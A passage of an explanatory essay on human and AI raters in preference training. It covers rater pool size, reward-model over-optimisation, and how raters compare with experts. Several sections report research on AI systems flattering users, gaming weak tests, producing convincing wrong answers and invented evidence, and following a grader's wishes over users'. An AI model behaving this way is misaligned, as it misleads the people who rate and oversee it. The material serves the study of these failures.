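Homan and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they scored systems differently. They treated the average human rating of each item as the target and measured how far a system's rating fell from it. A single rating is a poor estimate of that target. Suppose individual ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of 20, and compare a perfect system with one that is always 5 points too high. Measured against a single rater, their average errors differ by only 0.5 points, because most of each error comes from variation in the rater's judgement. Measured against the average of 100 raters, they differ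 by 3.4 points. With 1,000 ratings in all, the gap is about 3.3 times its standard error if the developer uses 1,000 items with one rater each, and about 4.7 times if it uses ten items with 100 raters each.

In simulations that Homan and colleagues fitted to real datasets, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. With 1,000 items, a developer needed at least 25 raters per item to show a significant difference between two systems on this measure. But when they counted the items on which one system came closer to the target than the other, adding items helped more than adding raters, because noise that changes the size of a difference often doesn't change which system is closer.

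Those simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita and colleagues kept track of raters across items when they compared their two simulated systems. The table shows the smallest number of ratings they tried that was enough to distinguish the systems, and the number of raters per item that worked best with that many ratings.

| Dataset | What they compared | Ratings needed | Raters per item |
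|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | Most popular label | 5,000 | 40 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | Shares choosing each label | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | Most popular label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Shares choosing each label | 1,000 | 20 |

An analysis that ignored who rated what would have suggested 40 raters instead of 100 for the shares in the safety data, and 9 instead of 20 for the toxic comments. This is probably because people carry their personal leanings from item to item, so the developer needs more people to average them out. In the safety data, every rater judged every conversation, so the only way to include more people was to add raters to each item. In other projects, a developer can include more people by giving each of them fewer items.

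Riley and colleagues limited the effect of raters' individual biases in another way, by having the same translator rate every system's version of a document. This made the rankings much more stable, and about twice as stable in the English–German data as with no such rule. A harsh rater lowers every system's score and so has little effect on their order. This helps explain why one rating per item was enough in their study.

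A developer who wants to measure disagreement needs many raters per item. If 60% of the public would object to a joke, the share who object in a random sample of five has a typical error of 22 percentage points. With ten raters the error is 15 points, and with 100 it is 5. With only one vote per joke, a developer can't tell, even from a million jokes, whether 60% of the public objects to each joke or everyone objects to 60% of the jokes and no one objects to the rest.

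A developer can use the same budget to train a reward model and to study disagreement among raters. It could collect one vote on most pairs of answers for training, and many votes on a random sample of pairs, recording who cast them, to learn which kinds of answer divide the raters.

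## What happens when an AI system is trained to please the pool

After training a reward model, a developer uses its scores to choose among answers. In best-of-n sampling, the AI system writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the system to write high-scoring answers more often. Either way, the developer is searching for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because raters overrate answers of that kind. A wider search finds better answers, but it also finds answers that are more badly overrated.

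### Why searching magnifies a shared error

Suppose raters score answers directly, and each score has three independent parts:

score = true quality + shared error + individual noise

All three follow a bell curve centred on zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, shared error 0.5, and one rater's noise 2. Shared error varies from answer to answer but is the same for every rater, so averaging n raters' scores shrinks only the noise:

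variance of the average score = 1 + 0.25 + 4/n

On a randomly chosen answer, the errors average zero. On a high-scoring answer they are usually positive, because a positive error helped to make the score high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case becomes

expected quality = score × (variance of quality / variance of score)

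With one rater, error accounts for 81% (4.25/5.25) of a selected answer's excess score, the amount by which its score exceeds the average. With a hundred raters, it accounts for 22% (0.29/1.29). This share never falls below 20% (0.25/1.25), however many raters the developer adds.

The next table applies this to the best of 1,000 answers. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

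| Raters per answer | Excess score | True quality | Shared error | Individual noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 2.52 | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 3.68 | 2.85 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0 |

Going from one rater to a hundred doubles the quality of the chosen answer, so the extra raters are well worth having. It also doubles the shared error in that answer, because random noise no longer keeps the search from selecting for that error. Searching through more answers increases the shared error too. With unlimited raters, the average answer has no shared error, but the best of 10 has 0.34 and the best of 1,000 has 0.72.

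These figures depend on several assumptions. Error has to be unrelated to quality, and as variable among the best answers as among ordinary ones. Very large errors have to be as rare as the bell curve implies. Raters also score every candidate here, whereas in practice a reward model predicts their choices and adds errors of its own. If the assumptions hold, searching harder always finds a better answer on average, though the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest. (An error that raised every answer's score equally would do no harm, since it wouldn't change their order.)

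Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch can lower quality if some rating errors are rare but large. Suppose raters judge quality perfectly, except that one answer in 500 contains an invented statistic that fools them all and adds 6 points to its score, whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of 10 answers has an average quality of 1.5, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 2.1. But 86% of batches of 1,000 include at least one answer with an invented statistic, and such an answer nearly always wins. The winner's average quality drops to 0.9 while its score keeps rising.

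### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Buying enough votes from people would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked how the gold model scored the same answers.

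As the search intensified, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the search has moved from the system's ordinary answers. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve based on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve with the same rise and fall.

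The raters in this experiment were in effect perfect, since the gold model's preference counted as the truth. The decline came entirely from the smaller models' failure to copy the gold model exactly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real raters also choose answers that only appear to be what they want, a problem the experiment could not capture.

More comparisons improved the results, but recent work suggests that the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derived an upper limit on how much a search can improve the average answer:

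gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

In this formula, σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the developer could search harder. If the logarithm is smaller, the comparisons contain too little information to support a harder search, and further search mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

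In the experiment, the best achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of M. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. The pattern also held when the researchers flipped a third of the labels at random. Unlike these random errors, however, an error that the raters share would not average out.

Training directly on comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar over-optimisation in systems trained this way, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Adjusting the training to discourage long answers did not fix it and may have made it worse.

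### Flattery learned from ratings

Raters can share a preference for answers that agree with the user, and a search can magnify this error. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 project on 23 features, such as friendliness and truthfulness. It then used the results to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

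The researchers then tried 266 misconceptions, including that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer and that the colour red angers bulls. For each one, five raters chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and an answer that argued for the misconception. The second answer was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The raters could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the more plausible misconceptions, and a majority vote did not remove that pattern.

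The reward model for Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, had the same weakness. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time. For the most plausible misconceptions, it scored the falsehood above a full correction 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues also instructed an AI system to argue for the misconceptions and used this reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. For the most plausible misconceptions, about 75% of the winning answers still failed to refute the falsehood, compared with about 25% when they used a judge that always favored the truth.

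Those models are long obsolete, and how much raters favor agreement varies between pools. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to measure how strongly answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons where the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share where it agreed less.

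| Dataset | Who judged | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Paid raters playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The clearest warning sign is the 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena, where people judged answers to their own questions. Even appropriate agreement can cause problems, since a reward model trained on many examples where the user is right may learn to reward agreement itself.

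Raters are probably not the main source of flattery in every system. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of their training, using three measures of flattery. The models already flattered users heavily after learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training increased flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and reduced it in most of the others. These were small models, and their developers trained them directly on preferences instead of running a long search against a reward model. The study is therefore good evidence that flattery often starts before preference training, but weaker evidence about how much such a search would add.

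The best-known case involved ratings from ordinary users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that these clicks can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

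A small change in the weight of such a signal can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward subtracts one point for a flattering answer, and users' clicks add two. If clicks have 20% of the weight, a flattering answer loses 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At 40%, it gains 0.2 points (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1), and the system learns to flatter.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, so the company released it. OpenAI's account is its own diagnosis of several changes made at once, not the result of an experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks. It is plausible, though, because a user has more reason than a paid rater to enjoy praise for the user's own idea.

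### Wrong answers that convince raters

Training can also make an AI system's mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a system's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the system read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the system wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

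The researchers trained the question-answering system twice, using a different reward model each time. One was based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in a larger set, because a pilot study found that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
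|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more accurate than before. The raters used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they hadn't become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of them made more errors when judging the model's work after it was trained, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

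The increase in accepted errors is worse for a large pool than for one rater. Suppose each of nine raters independently accepts a wrong answer 41% of the time. Their majority accepts it 29% of the time, so voting helps. If each accepts it 65% of the time, the majority accepts it 83% of the time. On the questions, RLHF raised the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers above 50%, where a majority vote accepts more errors than a single rater does.

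The system's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs became harder to read and better at passing the kind of tests raters write. In one example, a program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version had written one that passed 58.3% of the full set, yet it often failed the rater's first test.

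The experiment covered only two tasks, and both systems were small and are now out of date. It is still strong evidence that ordinary RLHF can lead systems to mislead raters, because nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the systems only for correct answers. Accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled raters far less often, which supports the explanation that the flawed rewards were to blame.

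A search can find misleading answers even if the system has no information about who is judging them. A more capable system might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Gao and colleagues expected their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

It is hard to tell whether a system is trying to please its grader or its user. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that its grader likes it may have inferred that the user likes it too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes the models followed. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and the later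 versions followed the grader's wishes more often.

That result comes from one model and one training run, and the conflict between grader and user was artificial. But if the grader is a reward model based on raters' choices, a system with this tendency has an incentive to exploit any mistake it has learned that raters make, and could do so even if no answer exploited that mistake during training.

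### Fresh judgements and checkable answers

One remedy is to keep asking raters to score the system's latest answers. In the model at the start of this section, when a single rater picks the best of 1,000 answers, that rater's score for it averages 7.4. A second rater would give the same answer only 1.8 on average, which reveals most of the exaggeration. Its true quality is 1.4, and the remaining 0.4 is error that the whole pool shares, so adding more raters from that pool would not reveal it.

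Fresh judgements are more useful against the reward model's own mistakes. If a reward model has learned to give long answers high scores and raters dislike the very long ones that result, their new votes can correct it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. Dividing the same amount of training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β × d × ln k, so four rounds add twice as much as two. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it includes no reduction in the loss from random noise because each new reward model has its own noise.

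Developers can avoid raters' errors when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards as the newest of the three main kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text. But the check has to be thorough. Wen's programming reward came from a program that ran two simple tests, and the system learned to pass them without solving the problem. When the researchers used the full set of tests instead, raters became better at judging how far to trust the system's programs.

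Checkable rewards also don't control behaviour outside the checked tasks. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3, a model that was trained with checkable rewards after its preference training. During that later stage, its score on a measure of how often it echoed users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Another model, Tülu 3, rose by only 1.5 points. Checkable rewards therefore don't reliably remove flattery, though neither result shows that they cause it in general.

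### Critiques written by AI

When no program can check an answer, a developer can give raters an AI-written critique listing possible mistakes. Checking a suspected error is often much easier than finding one. A rater with three minutes and a long passage may never notice an invented quotation, but can quickly search the passage for it if it is flagged in the critique.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to critique computer code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. On naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

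However, the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a good answer. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. Raters can therefore catch a critic's false reports, but they help less in finding bugs the critic missed.

If every rater sees the same critique, they will all tend to miss the mistakes it leaves out. Suppose raters working alone each have an independent 60% chance of spotting a mistake. Now suppose a critic points out 80% of mistakes, and raters recognise those 95% of the time. They spot only 30% of the mistakes the critic misses, because they read less carefully where the critique raises no problem.

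| Number of raters | Majority spots the mistake without a critique | Majority spots it with the same critique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 82% |
| 9 | 73% | 82% |
| 41 | 90% | 80% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

The critique helps a single rater a great deal but makes the pooled judgment of a hundred raters worse. This comparison overstates how well a large pool does without the critique, because some mistakes fool nearly everyone. Few developers can afford 41 votes per answer anyway, and with the small numbers of raters they use, a good critic is likely to help. But once most raters vote as the critique suggests, hiring more of them hardly improves the result.

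Kohli's nine AI judges often made the same errors, and a second critic from another company may likewise miss what the first missed. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked AI models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the same answer 89% of the time, whereas human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. The AI judges in the test matched the human labels on only 70% to 74% of the summaries. These figures imply that Gemini and GPT-5 both differed from the human label on at least a fifth of the summaries, when independent differences would have coincided on less than a tenth. Some of the labels were probably wrong, given how often the people disagreed, but the two models clearly tended to make the same judgments.

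The instructions for an AI judge can also introduce a shared error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then trained a small model to score well on them. The trained model wrongly agreed with users more often than when the criteria played those values down, by about three percentage points. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. A developer who asks an AI judge to be supportive could still get thousands of ratings that are too high for answers with the same mistakes.

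AI critics can also learn to please raters. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic with RLHF, so a convincing critique could earn a high score even if the bug was imaginary. Wen and colleagues observe that most research on using AI to help raters has not tested that help on the kind of subtle, misleading errors that RLHF produces.

A developer can test whether critiques help raters by planting known mistakes in some answers, including mistakes the critic misses, and comparing raters who see the critique with raters who don't. If the raters who see the critique also record a judgement before reading it, the developer can see whether critiques change raters' minds mostly when they are right or just as often when they are wrong.

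## How pooled raters compare with experts

When raters keep missing an AI system's mistakes, a developer can hire more raters or ask experts. AI researchers faced a similar choice long before RLHF, when they tried to give computers common sense by having people write it down.

### Two attempts to write down common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. Its trained specialists wrote everyday facts and rules in a formal logical language. Open Mind Common Sense, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened to the public around 2000, let volunteers type such facts into a website as ordinary sentences.

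The volunteers supplied hundreds of thousands of sentences within a few years, on whatever came to mind. Cyc covers more than its number of entries suggests, because a program can combine one general rule with many facts to reach new conclusions. A mistake in Cyc can also do more harm, because a false rule produces false conclusions wherever the program applies it, while a volunteer's false sentence adds only one error. The share of correct entries would therefore mean different things in the two projects, and neither project's size is evidence of its accuracy.

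Cyc was better placed to be consistent. Its specialists sorted statements into contexts, so that vampires could exist in fiction but not in biology, and tried to keep each context free of contradictions. Two volunteers could type opposite sentences without either of them noticing. Cyc paid for its consistency with decades of skilled labour, whereas Open Mind's contributors worked for nothing. The wider Open Mind Initiative tried to make such tasks "easy and fun", as Snow, O’Connor and colleagues (2008) describe in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*

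The projects differed in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise. Snow and colleagues asked experts and ordinary raters the same questions, which is more informative.

### Where a few raters matched an expert

The researchers took five language tasks that experts had already labelled and paid ten workers on Mechanical Turk to label each item again. In the first task, six experts had scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative each headline was. The researchers measured how closely one expert's scores followed the average of the other five. They then worked out how many workers' scores they had to average to follow the experts' scores as closely as a single expert did.

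| What people scored | Correlation for one expert | Correlation for ten raters, averaged | Raters needed to match the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.76 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.69 | More than 10 |

On average, four raters were enough. But the test sets a pool against a single expert, and averaging would help experts too. Suppose any two experts' scores correlate at ρ. The average of k experts then correlates with the average of m others at

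√(R_k × R_m), where R_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

One expert's correlation with the other five averaged 0.60 across the seven scales, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.45 between any two experts. For two experts pooled together, the formula gives √(0.62 × 0.80) ≈ 0.70. The ten raters averaged 0.69, so they did about as well as two experts on this task, if the experts were equally good and their errors were independent.

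The other four tasks had no comparable expert score for each number of raters, so the results are for ten.

- Does one sentence follow from another? The majority vote matched the experts' labels on 89.7% of pairs. Experts had matched one another on 91% and 96% of pairs in two parts of the collection.
- Which of two events happened first? The vote matched the experts' labels 94% of the time. There is no expert figure for this simplified version of the task.
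- How similar are two words? The average score correlated at 0.952 with an earlier study's scores. Ten people in another study had reached 0.958.
- Does "president" mean the head of a company, of the United States or of another country? The vote matched the experts' labels on 176 of 177 examples.

In the one exception, the expert label for "the Egyptian president" was the head of a company. Nine of the ten raters correctly chose the head of a country. Any test that treats expert labels as the truth would have counted their answer as a mistake.

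Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to recognise emotions from the words in a headline. On five of the seven scales, it did better when it learned from one Mechanical Turk rater's label per headline than when it learned from one expert's labels, even though a single rater was less accurate than a single expert. The researchers suggest that a program trained on one expert learned that expert's personal slant, while the Mechanical Turk labels came from several people, so no one slant dominated.

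All 21,690 labels cost $25.82, or about a tenth of a cent each. That price is a poor guide to what developers would pay now. In a 2026 German study, raters on Prolific cost about 5 cents per judgement, at £9 an hour.

That study is Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* Six raters looked for hostility towards immigrants in comments on German political parties' TikTok accounts. In a first trial, raters answered a single broad question and hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.175). The researchers then split the question in two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and, if so, whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement rose to an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49, which is still modest.

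An expert labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the raters' answers and matched the majority on 106 of them (88.3%). The match was 96.3% on comments where the raters were unanimous, so at least ten of the 14 mismatches were on comments that had divided the raters. The expert also agreed with individual raters more (average kappa of 0.65) than the raters agreed with one another (0.47). One would expect this if the raters' individual errors were mostly random and voting removed them.

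Because the study used only one expert, it can't show who was right about the 14. Still, it suggests that a developer who needs this kind of label gains little by paying an expert to read every comment.

### When the task gets harder

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, asked people to label German restaurant reviews in two tasks. In the easier task, they chose what a sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive or negative. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words naming what was being judged. The researchers trained AI models on 1,000 sentences labelled in different ways, then tested them on 924 sentences that two experts had labelled together.

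| Source of the training labels | Score on the easier task | Score on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters from Prolific, by majority | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Three students, by majority | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| One expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

These scores run from 0 to 100 and account for both missed and false labels. They are for a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on each set of labels. Some other models showed a bigger gap on the harder task, of up to 13 points.

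Majority voting probably caused part of the loss. Raters can agree that a sentence praises the food but mark slightly different words, so no exact answer gets two votes out of three. If each rater marks the correct phrase 60% of the time and the wrong phrases all differ, the vote produces no label in about 35% of cases. Consistent with this, the raters' pooled labels contained noticeably fewer opinions than the expert's.

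Some of the six-point gap also reflects the expert's knowledge of labelling conventions rather than better judgement. The two experts who labelled the test sentences refined the guidelines as they worked, including the rules for where a phrase begins and ends, and the expert who prepared the training labels followed the updated version. A developer who wants labels to follow detailed rules has good reason to hire people who know the rules, but could also teach the conventions to raters who stay on the project long enough.

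### Where raters and experts diverged

The gap can be much wider when people judge quality. *SummEval* (2020), a public collection of scored news summaries, includes ratings of the same summaries by experts and by ordinary raters. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports almost no correlation between raters' average scores and experts'. Three experts and five raters scored 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 AI systems for each of 100 articles, from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The correlations between the two groups ranged from 0.006 to 0.072, although each group's averages were steady enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.8. Narayanan rules out careless clicking as the explanation, because one rater's scores correlated at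 about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

Narayanan also found that the article a summary came from accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the raters' scores, while the system that wrote it accounted for only about 1%, no more than chance would produce. For the experts' scores, the system accounted for 18% to 34%. The five raters' scores would therefore not have helped a developer find out which of the 16 systems wrote the best summaries. This criticism holds even if the experts were wrong about particular summaries, as long as the systems really did differ in quality.

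It isn't clear why the groups diverged. They received the same instructions, but the experts scored everything twice, and in the second round they could see one another's first scores. Agreement among the experts (alpha) was 0.41 in the first round, slightly below the raters' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. So part of the experts' final agreement came from the procedure, and a developer who looked only at first-round agreement would have chosen the raters.

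Translation provides a clearer case because both groups used the same scale. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined entries from a 2020 translation competition. The competition's raters had scored Chinese-to-English translations against a reference translation, without reading the Chinese, and had ranked a professional human translation last of nine entries. Freitag and colleagues had ordinary raters and professional translators score ten translations of the same texts from 0 to 6.

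| Chinese-to-English translation | Rank from ordinary raters | Rank from professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 2 | 1 |
| Human translation B | 7 | 2 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 1 | 7 |
| DeepMind (machine) | 3 | 8 |

The ordinary raters hardly distinguished between the translations. The eight they rated highest were within 0.12 points of one another, so small chance differences could have changed the order. The professionals rated even the weaker human translation 0.26 points above the best machine translation. Other professionals, who marked every error instead of giving an overall score, produced nearly the same ranking.

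From English to German, the ordinary raters did better and agreed with the professionals on the top two, both human translations. A third human translation, in which linguists had deliberately avoided literal wording, came third with the professionals and fifth with the ordinary raters. It came tenth in the original competition, even though the raters for that language pair were researchers and translators, so the rating method can evidently mislead people with relevant training too.

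Ordinary raters also tend to give machine translations higher marks than professionals do. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that Castilho and colleagues found this in 2017 in all the language pairs they tested, covering 11 languages. Castilho and colleagues argue that people without knowledge of translation may not notice the subtle differences that make one version more suitable.

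### When the expert may be the wrong judge

Raters were also lenient about emotional support, though there they were less obviously wrong. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three experts in communication and a varying number of ordinary raters scored the replies on 21 measures, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unwanted advice.

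The median agreement between experts was 0.58, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The median agreement between the raters and the experts' median score was 0.33. The raters gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures. In one conversation, the supporter responded to a personal trouble by saying we all wish things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's experience as something everyone goes through. One rater agreed, but others saw it as validation, understanding or encouragement to say more.

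Some conversations had only one rater, which would make pooled ratings look less reliable than they are. But where there were several raters, averaging their ratings did not close the gap with experts, which suggests that the raters shared a bias.

For nine of the measures, the researchers could also compare the scores with what the support seekers had said about the replies they received. On six of the nine, the ordinary raters came closer to those answers than the experts did, with median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11 respectively. Kumar and colleagues warn that the ordinary raters and the support seekers may both have been generous out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if neither group had judged well. That is possible, but people usually know better than an expert whether a reply made them feel understood.

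An AI developer therefore has to decide what the score is for. Experts are better judges of whether a chatbot follows the methods that counsellors teach, while users' own reports are better evidence of whether it makes them feel heard. However, a chatbot trained to maximise those reports might learn to flatter.

### Questions beyond the pool's knowledge

Some questions have a definite answer that ordinary raters can't find, even with time and a search engine. GPQA is a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those subjects so that the answers would be hard to find on the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that other experts, who held or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field, got 65% right, or 74% after leaving out cases where they later recognised a mistake. Highly skilled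 people from outside the field spent more than half an hour per question on average, with free use of the web, and got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Could a pool of the outsiders match one of the experts? The 34% figure fits two very different answers.

1. Suppose each outsider has a 34% chance of being right on every question and a 22% chance of picking each of the three wrong options. The right answer is then the most popular choice in the long run, and about 30 independent outsiders would match an expert who is right 65% of the time.
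2. Suppose instead that every outsider can work out 12% of the questions and guesses on the rest. Their accuracy is again 34% (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25). But a pool of any size also gets 34%, because everyone already knows the 12%, and a vote among guesses is still a guess.

The pool's accuracy probably falls between the two cases, but it would be worse than either if a misleading option attracted most outsiders. Even in the favourable case, the developer would pay for about 15 hours of skilled work per question to match one expert's answer.

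Outsiders who compared AI answers to such questions would also have little to go on but length, fluency and tone.

### Experts disagree too

Experts often disagree with each other on questions of professional judgement, which complicates the case for using them. Two recent studies asked experts to score research ideas written by AI systems. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and their scores correlated at 0.57 on average. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56.

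A developer could gain a lot by averaging the scores of three experts instead of relying on one. If two experts correlate at 0.57, the formula for averaging implies that one expert's scores correlate at about 0.75 with the average of an unlimited number of similar experts, and that the average of three correlates at about 0.89.

Experts may not agree even with their own earlier judgements. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some of the business proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 25% had fallen by one point and 37.5% had risen by one. These percentages are all exact multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been tiny. No score moved by more than a point, which suggests drifting standards more than random answers.

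Experts also differ in how strict they are. Six professionals marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations for Freitag and colleagues. The strictest gave an average of 6.3 penalty points per passage, and the most lenient gave 3.5. This 2.8-point gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap between the best human translation and the best machine translation. If the strictest professional had judged only human translations and the most lenient only machine ones, the machine translations could have scored better. The researchers avoided this by having each professional judge all ten versions of the same documents.

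In the most detailed study of expert disagreement, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals written by an AI system. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion, to see whether they were more than one person's opinion.

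Before discussion, researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected from coin flips. If one proposal in every pair was better and the researchers erred independently, each would have been right about 62% of the time, since 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53.

| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
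|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

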